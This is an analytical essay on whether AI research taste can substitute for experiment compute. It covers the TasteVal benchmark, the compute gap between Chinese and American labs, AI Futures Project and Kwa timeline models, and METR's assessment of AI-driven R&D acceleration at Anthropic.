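In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of research taste: how well an AI model designs experiments for a given problem and learns from the results. They wrote eight new tasks on work such as choosing training data, training small language models and protecting models against hostile prompts. They keep these tasks secret so that AI developers can't train on them, but they published one example task that they didn't use. In it, the AI model must choose 500 million tokens from a large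 pool of unfiltered web text in nine languages, so that a tiny model trained on them predicts text well in all nine.

The AI model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The tested model then chooses the next experiment. Because it never writes code, its programming skill can't raise its score for research taste, meaning its judgment about which experiments to run. Each attempt may use 40 hours of work on a single H100 chip and 120 hours in total.

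For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts with recent experience at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. The experts worked under the same limits as the AI models and with the same AI programmer. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was the standard for the AI models.

The main score is a *compute multiplier*. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and the AI reaches it in 20, the AI's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

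Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold in a year, while labs' compute has recently grown about three- or fourfold a year. If this doubling applied to the labs' real work and continued, better research taste would soon add more to their experiments than new chips do.

Jaffe and Sherburn found much slower progress on another measure. When they compared only each model's final result with the expert's, regardless of how long the model took, the best models' scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. This is consistent with the three-month trend because results usually improve more slowly as an attempt goes on. A model that matches the expert in half the time may do only slightly better with the remaining hours. A lab that wants the best possible model cares about the final result, so the three-month trend probably overstates how quickly the lab's work would improve.

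Jaffe and Sherburn also tested directly whether more AI thinking can replace experiment compute. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran instead of waiting for them to finish. It began to write down numerical predictions and decide in advance what would make it stop a run. It got the same results with about 28% less chip time, but its total cost rose by 53%. The improvement could be due to chance, since the confidence interval includes zero improvement.

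Predicting an experiment's result without running it would save the most compute. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 past experiments and asked them to predict the scores. They compared the models with a simple baseline, which guesses that each score will equal the previous one. The best models have closed about half the gap between the baseline's accuracy and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. If the current trend continues, they would close 90% of the gap in about October 2030. This skill is improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier.

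### Does TasteVal carry over to the frontier?

The most obvious reason for doubt is that TasteVal's tasks are small. One of Hugging Face's small tests for SmolLM3 used seven times as much compute as a whole TasteVal attempt, and GPT-4.5's final training run probably used at least two million times as much. Scoring a result on TasteVal also typically takes under ten minutes, so a model can learn from many rounds of trial and error, while a frontier researcher may have to choose the next large run after seeing only a few results.

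With so few results, researchers must be able to tell a real improvement from luck, and the experts did this better than the AI models. The strongest of the experts began by measuring how much results varied when nothing changed, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

Real research also rarely has a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model didn't know exactly how they would judge its work. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drops could be chance. The experts never tried these versions and might also have done worse on them.

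In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that this problem affects AI tests in general. He compares METR's time horizons with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than the tests suggest. He thinks test designers favour tasks with a clear right answer because software can mark them. TasteVal's tasks were also designed to have clear scores.

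If models improve at real research as fast as they do on TasteVal, a lower starting level would not matter much. With a doubling time of three months, a model that is half as good at real research as on TasteVal is only three months behind. Both models' scores fell by a similar amount on the unclear tasks, which is weak evidence that the growth rate carries over to real research. But the fast trend has lasted less than a year, and it could slow if it came from skills that models have nearly mastered.

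Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that it did. They classified 540 of the models' final submissions, and most tuned a known method or combined several. None contained an important part new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so 40 hours on one chip is probably too little to show whether a model can invent something like the transformer. TasteVal also gives every model its problem, whereas OpenAI's researchers say they still have an advantage in choosing which ideas to pursue.

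Its budget also measures time on one chip rather than the number of chips. A multiplier of 2 means reaching a result in half the time on the same hardware, which is what a lab needs when each test depends on the last. The multiplier doesn't show that an AI could manage a large cluster well, where a researcher must choose a hundred experiments at once, before seeing any results.

Jaffe and Sherburn applied the trend to Cunningham and colleagues' question of when AI research could sustain its own acceleration. Their figure for engineers' productivity fell well short of the threshold, but it left out gains from choosing better experiments. If AI directed every experiment and TasteVal's trend held at the frontier, progress would sustain itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If human researchers still took a third of the research budget, progress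 would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

### Labs with much less compute

Chinese labs have had far fewer chips than American ones, partly because of US export controls. By common estimates, China has perhaps a tenth of America's AI compute. Yet Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of only about seven months since 2023. They still seem to be behind, since Jaffe and Sherburn excluded two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, from their trend for frontier models in October 2026.

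Computing power can differ more between individual labs than between countries. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute for 2025 was about 25 times Z.ai's and 50 times MiniMax's, although large Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba can afford more compute than these two.

A seven-month gap is smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. Effective compute at the frontier has been growing about 10.7-fold a year, so a lab with equally good algorithms but a largest training run a tenth the size of its rival's should be about a year behind. If having a tenth of its rival's experiment compute also made the lab's algorithms a tenth as efficient, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's equation implies when λ equals β, it should be nearly two years behind.

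One explanation is that experiments matter less than the equation implies. Another is that Chinese labs don't have to make every discovery themselves. American companies publish some of their methods, researchers change jobs, and a new product shows competitors what is possible even when its maker explains nothing. For example, once OpenAI released a model that reasons at length before answering, every other lab knew that this was worth trying. A lab that knows an approach works can skip most of the failed experiments that led to it.

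Chinese labs may also train on the outputs of American models, a practice known as *distillation*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese competitors of doing so on a large scale. Distillation transfers abilities that the American lab developed through its own experiments and training, so the resulting model can score well on tests without comparable compute. If the accusations are right, test scores make Chinese labs' own research look more productive than it is.

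The gap may also be longer than seven months. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so outsiders compare Chinese models with American ones that are already some months old.

People at Chinese labs have said that a lack of compute holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He also estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result, because their training methods and data were less efficient. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model has less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

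In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs could put huge amounts of compute into research on the next generation, while serving customers took up most of his own team's compute. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. Executives who want more chips have a reason to make such claims, but Lin's complaint is specifically about experiments, and it fits how American labs divide their compute.

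The steady gap is compatible with compute having a substantial effect on the speed of research. A lab that stays seven months behind is improving as fast as the leader, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's equation predicts that two labs whose compute triples every year will improve at the same rate even if one has ten times as much. The difference in compute determines only how far behind the smaller lab is.

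If Chinese labs rely heavily on American discoveries, their success is also weak evidence of what would happen if compute stopped growing everywhere, because a lab that follows others can do well with few experiments only while those others run many. Stronger evidence would be a lab taking the lead with a tenth of its rivals' compute and without their ideas, which no Chinese lab has yet done.

### Why the two sides read the same evidence differently

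Toner and colleagues' report describes a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts discussed how far AI might automate AI research. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability, or slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people at some important tasks.

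They often talked past each other because they imagined the process differently. Toner and colleagues describe four versions:

- In the *explosion* version, AI does a growing share of the research, and faster progress soon removes whatever it can't yet do.
- In the *fizzle* version, AI also takes over more and more of the work, but each round of research brings too little improvement to keep the acceleration going.
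- In the *Amdahl's law* version, AI never learns to do some of the work, and those tasks limit the speed of everything else. The name comes from a rule in computing that speeding up one part of a program helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time.
- In the *expanding pie* version, research keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain essential even if progress is very fast.

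Toner and colleagues give compute as an example of an input that might yield too little progress, so a shortage of it could produce the fizzle. Such a shortage also resembles Amdahl's law, with waiting for experiments as the slow part. But their report mentions compute only briefly, alongside tasks that are hard to automate and a lack of real-world data, while Forethought's interviewees put compute first. They may have done so because the interviewers told them to assume that AI could already do all the work.

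Toner and colleagues doubted that new data would settle the argument, because each group can explain away evidence against it. In January 2026 they knew of no test of how well AI proposes experiments and draws lessons from them. Jaffe and Sherburn published one, TasteVal, nine months later, but both groups can fit its results to their views. Those who expect an explosion can point to the three-month doubling time, and those who expect a plateau can reply that TasteVal's tasks are small, clearly defined and quick to score, the kind of work AI was always likely to master first.

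OpenAI's experiment counts have the same weakness. If the number of experiments per researcher has levelled off, that could be the first sign of a compute bottleneck, or it could mean that agents are choosing better experiments and need fewer of them. Readers could tell which only if OpenAI published how much compute the experiments used and how much they improved its models.

Toner and colleagues list some measurements that would help, including the pace of a lab's algorithmic progress and how the lab divides its compute between experiments designed by people and by AI. The division of compute would be harder to dismiss than a survey or a test score, because when chips are scarce, giving them to a researcher with poor judgment about experiments leaves fewer for better work.

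## How current AGI forecasts model experiment compute

To predict when AGI will arrive, forecasters must estimate how much compute a lab will have, how much of it will go to experiments and how much faster research will go as a result. The AI Futures Project has published unusually detailed estimates and has revised them several times since April 2025, when it released *AI 2027*. In that scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates AI research and builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost everything, by the end of 2027.

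### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

The scenario's hardware numbers come from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow about 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Better chips would multiply compute by 1.35 a year and higher production by 1.65, with packaging and high-bandwidth memory limiting production. He also expected the leading company's share to rise from about 5% to 15–20%, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

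The outcomes below are for OpenAI, except in the first row. Dean gave two slightly different estimates of spending.

| | Dean's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100s | More than 15 million |
| Leading lab's compute in 2025 | 1 million H100s on average | 0.4 million at the start of the year, 1.7 million at the end |
| Its compute spending in 2025 | $12.5 billion to $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
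| Its compute spending in 2026 | $30 billion to $40 billion | $50 billion committed |
| Its power capacity at the end of 2027 | 10 gigawatts | OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts |

The hardware has arrived roughly on schedule, and OpenAI is spending more than Dean expected. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than the threefold annual growth from 2023 to 2025.

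Dean was much less sure how a lab would divide its compute, and called that part of the forecast a best guess. He estimated that experiments took 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and would take 6% of the leading lab's in 2026. He expected the share to jump to 35% by the last quarter of 2027, because the lab would have plenty of AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas. He gave only 6% to running the AI researchers, since a larger share would leave them with too little compute for experiments.

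In chips, this is a 500-fold increase, from 10,000 H100s for experiments in 2024 to about 5 million in late 2027. The lab's growth accounts for a factor of 60, and the larger share of chips used for experiments accounts for a factor of nine.

The factor of nine is probably far too high, because experiments already took much more than 4%. OpenAI's categories imply that research compute was nearly a fifth of its total in 2024. Dean assigned 40% to training runs, but Epoch AI estimated that final runs used only about 7%, so much of the rest of that 40% was presumably experimental too. A lab that moves from a fifth to 35% less than doubles its share, so it has to get nearly all of its additional experiments from new hardware.

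The scenario's timelines model, a separate calculation that produced dates for a superhuman coder, counted only labour as an input to software progress and left out experiment compute. AI programmers in the model could therefore speed up research even if they had no chips to test their code on, which is the shortage Dean's forecast described.

### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the old calculation with the AI Futures Model, which includes experiment compute. Like Davidson's model of 2023, it is a loop:

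1. Human programmers and AI agents together supply coding labour. As AI improves, it can do a larger share of the coding tasks. The Automated Coder arrives when AI using 5% of the lab's compute could replace all the human programmers.
2. Coding labour and experiment compute combine to give *experiment throughput*, the rate at which the lab completes experiments.
3. Research taste multiplies the value of those experiments. A lab that chooses twice as well learns twice as much from the same number.
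4. The resulting research effort makes software more efficient, though each gain is harder to find than the last.
5. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how good the next AI is at coding and at research taste.

Steps 2 to 4 use the same kind of formulas as the economic models of AI research. In simplified form:

X = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

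dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × T × X

X is experiment throughput, K is experiment compute, L is coding labour, T is research taste and A is the efficiency of the lab's software. The group's median for ρ is about −0.15, which makes labour and compute mild complements.

The model also penalises parallel labour, because a hundred programmers can't finish a project a hundred times as fast as one. Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, notes that L grows roughly with the square root of parallel labour. A hundredfold increase in programmers, human or AI, therefore counts the same as making programmers work ten times as fast.

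If compute and labour have equal weight (a = 0.5) and compute stays fixed, a hundred times as many programmers would raise throughput 6.8-fold without the penalty but only 2.9-fold with it. Research taste (T) multiplies the whole result, so doubling it doubles the pace of research even if compute stays fixed.

For this reason, the model's fastest accelerations usually depend on research taste. Once AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding help less and less because the lab runs short of experiment compute. Progress on fixed hardware can then keep accelerating only if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Taste improves too slowly for this under the median settings of Eli Lifland, another of the model's creators. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling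 takes less time than the one before, and in some of the others, the acceleration stops until the lab gets more compute.

The model leaves out some ways around a shortage of chips. Lifland expects labs with vast amounts of AI labour to shift towards research that needs less compute, and expects AI to speed up the design and manufacture of hardware. The first version also had no explicit training runs, so the lab could use each software improvement without delay. The group added training runs in August 2026, which lowered the chance of a very fast acceleration. Kokotajlo also wants to study limits on serial speed, since the model treats the supply of experiment compute as the bottleneck, rather than the time each experiment takes.

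### What the change did to the date

With median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it has automated coding | About 2 years |
| Including experiment compute | About 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in the lab's compute and workforce | About 1 year |
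| Other changes, mostly to the time-horizon trend | About 1 year |

Compute therefore accounted for between one and two years of the delay, since the third row also covers the human workforce. The largest item came partly from correcting mistakes in the old model, which had treated software progress as if it never got harder and had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could fully replace programmers.

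Including experiment compute delays the forecast date because AI programmers alone can no longer speed up research. The delay is only a year because the lab in the model keeps getting more chips, and it would be longer on fixed hardware.

### Kwa's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and small changes to some of them have large effects. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published a version with eight parameters, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its main equation is

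dA/dt ∝ (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

Here L is human labour only, C is the lab's compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, so when f is 90%, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%.

Kwa deliberately made some assumptions that lead to later dates. In his model, AI never automates everything, and research taste isn't a separate skill that can become superhuman. He assumed that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and that growth then slows from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. He also assumed that human labour doubles each year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research and development in 2032.

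Kwa found that the forecast date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly better AI leads to more automation. The relative weight of labour and compute had only a modest effect. He explains that automation multiplies labour and new chips multiply compute, so both inputs grow fast and it matters little which one is weighted more heavily in the formula.

Hardware growth still matters in Kwa's model. At the midpoints of his ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. Raising the automated share of research from 38%, his midpoint for January 2026, to 99% multiplies the labour available for each remaining task by about 62, but speeds up research only 2.4-fold. Growth in compute gives the same speed-up in 16 months. Kwa's sensitivity tests vary the other inputs but keep the same path for compute, so they don't show how much later the forecast date would be if hardware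 growth were slower. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. The wall he describes starts with compute and human labour growing more slowly from about 2030.

### How far slower compute growth moves the dates

Whitfill and colleagues went furthest in testing this. In the model they used, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of AI time horizons. When they added human researchers, using estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%. They didn't add AI researchers, so AI can't speed up its own development in either version.

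Most of the delay estimates assume that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. In the data on Llama and Qwen models, the gains seemed to level off slightly at the highest levels of compute. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, a slowdown delayed AI that can do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two, because harder tasks then took even more compute.

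| Model | What slows down | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Projected growth in the leading lab's compute and workforce | Superhuman coder | About 1 year |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's compute, after about 2028 | Week-long tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | The same | Month-long tasks, 50% success | 4 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | The same | Month-long tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
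| Whitfill and colleagues, diminishing gains | The same | Week-long tasks, 50% success | 7 years |

The two groups disagree about the size of the delay mainly because they disagree about what drives progress. In most simulations with the AI Futures Model, more than half of the progress towards AGI comes from software, which AI labour helps to produce. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, all progress ultimately comes from compute. They say this holds only while compute is the bottleneck, or until a software intelligence explosion begins.

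### How the dates moved in 2026

In its first three updates, the AI Futures Project mainly forecast the Automated Coder. These are each forecaster's medians, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving:

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
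| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |

The April changes came from tests of AI agents. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered their estimates of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively, because of results from new models. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

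By August the group wanted to rely less on time horizons, since nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added forecasts based on revenue and on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2. He assumed that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles every five months and that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. The extra speed would then grow from 1 to 19 in just over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028.

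The data behind the starting figure vary widely. In surveys, Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, an uplift of 4. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

None of these revisions came from a more optimistic hardware forecast. Halstead noted in August that the group hadn't updated the model's compute inputs since December, although he had come to expect more spending on data centres. Kokotajlo kept the same assumptions about chips but shortened his median timeline by about two years because AI agents had improved faster than he expected.

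In November the group shortened its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their most important new evidence was a METR report on Anthropic.

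### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026 and interviewed about 15 of its staff.

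Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that the figure rose when METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

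METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the doubling in the speed of progress. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Part of progress comes from larger training runs, and METR was confident that those hadn't started growing faster, so software must have accelerated more than the total. Effective compute had been growing 10.7-fold a year. Doubling that pace, so that two years' growth happens in one, gives 114-fold growth a year. If training compute still supplies 3.6-fold, algorithms must now be improving about 32-fold a year instead of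 threefold.

Such a large change is a reason for caution about the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several weaknesses that METR acknowledged. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in general ability. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Staff reported in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

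METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or new algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders can't check the conclusion, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report, along with most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster.

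Even if METR is right, the company it studied, Anthropic, was increasing its spending on compute fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A lab can avoid a compute bottleneck by finding ways to need fewer experiments or by buying more chips, and Anthropic was doing at least the second.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit for this reason. When AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their additional ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

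software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share would attribute about 44% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half.

This fits Anthropic's rising compute bill, and it doesn't contradict METR's finding about training runs, because a lab can expand its experiments without making its final runs grow faster. But steady growth in research compute can't explain an acceleration, since ideas also get harder to find. For this explanation to work, Anthropic's experiment compute must have grown faster than in earlier years, and its total spending doesn't show whether it did. And if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful, AI would still be the original cause under Tadepalli's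 argument.

### How much the 2027 date depends on new hardware

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to make their November forecast. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending the trend in employees' reports of their own uplift gives mid-2028. The group also ran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. The median of those simulations is February 2027, but it moves later if they must also match a smaller acceleration in May.

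The extrapolations have no separate term for compute. They continue trends from a period when labs' compute was growing several-fold a year, so they implicitly assume that it will keep growing. The AI Futures Model includes compute explicitly, but new hardware has almost no time to affect a milestone three months away.

A rough calculation gives the size of the effect for a milestone a year away. Suppose the Superhuman AI Researcher needs one more year of progress at the doubled pace, or 114-fold growth in effective compute. Suppose also that the lab's training and experiment compute grow together, that Greenblatt's weights are right, and that ideas get harder to find at a rate within Kwa's range.

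| Growth in the lab's compute from now on | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year | 12 months |
| Half that rate, or 1.9-fold a year | About 15 months |
| None | 19 to 23 months |

If hardware growth stopped immediately, the milestone would be delayed by less than a year. Such a stop is very unlikely, because companies have already ordered or started building much of the capacity for 2027. Forecasts for 2027 therefore depend mostly on the chips that labs already have or will soon receive, and on whether AI is speeding up software as much as METR estimates.

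The date would depend much more on hardware if the acceleration were smaller or had come largely from research compute. A Superhuman AI Researcher that took five more years to develop instead of one would arrive after the period covered by labs' existing chip orders. New hardware could also matter more after the milestone. In Lifland's December version of the model, better research taste alone usually wasn't enough to keep progress accelerating. After seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research, he raised his estimates of how fast AI's taste improves and how much good taste helps, so continued acceleration in the model now depends less on new chips.

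### Reasons to doubt the 2027 date

Naam's objection that AI tests exaggerate what agents can do in real work applies to nearly all of this evidence. The AI Futures Model originally set its dates by extrapolating time horizons, and METR's measure of Anthropic's progress comes from tasks with checkable answers. A constant gap between tests and real work would only push the forecast dates back by a fixed period, but a gap that widens as tasks get longer would be a more serious problem, because a Superhuman AI Researcher must handle projects that last for months.

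The blog Second Thoughts made a related criticism of how the AI Futures Project grades its own scenario, *AI 2027*. The group had estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, but that figure mostly reflected test scores and data centre construction. AI's uplift to research had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue, which depends on customers finding AI useful, had since passed the prediction. In August the group raised its overall estimate to 70% to 90%, but uplift was still far behind the other measures. Lifland and colleagues now read the METR report as showing that the acceleration from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Since the estimate went from far behind schedule to ahead of it in three months, uplift is either changing very fast or hard to measure.

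Many of the models' inputs are also guesses. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters come from data, and Kwa calls his "educated guesses". One parameter sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Kwa found that changing it could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, a larger shift than any compute assumption produced. In August, Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed its existing views.

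People who accept METR's findings still differ over how far to extrapolate from them. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz was less surprised by the report than many others and thinks the situation is grim. But he also calls the extrapolation naive and acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or people could stop the labs.

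Several recent forecasts were too cautious, which is some reason to take the early dates seriously. In April, the AI Futures Project wrote that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection agrees with Lifland and colleagues' dates, but it isn't independent evidence, since they also relied on Anthropic's data.

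The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would speed up research sooner than it did. In December 2025, the group moved its forecasts later, even though the acceleration that METR reported had already begun.
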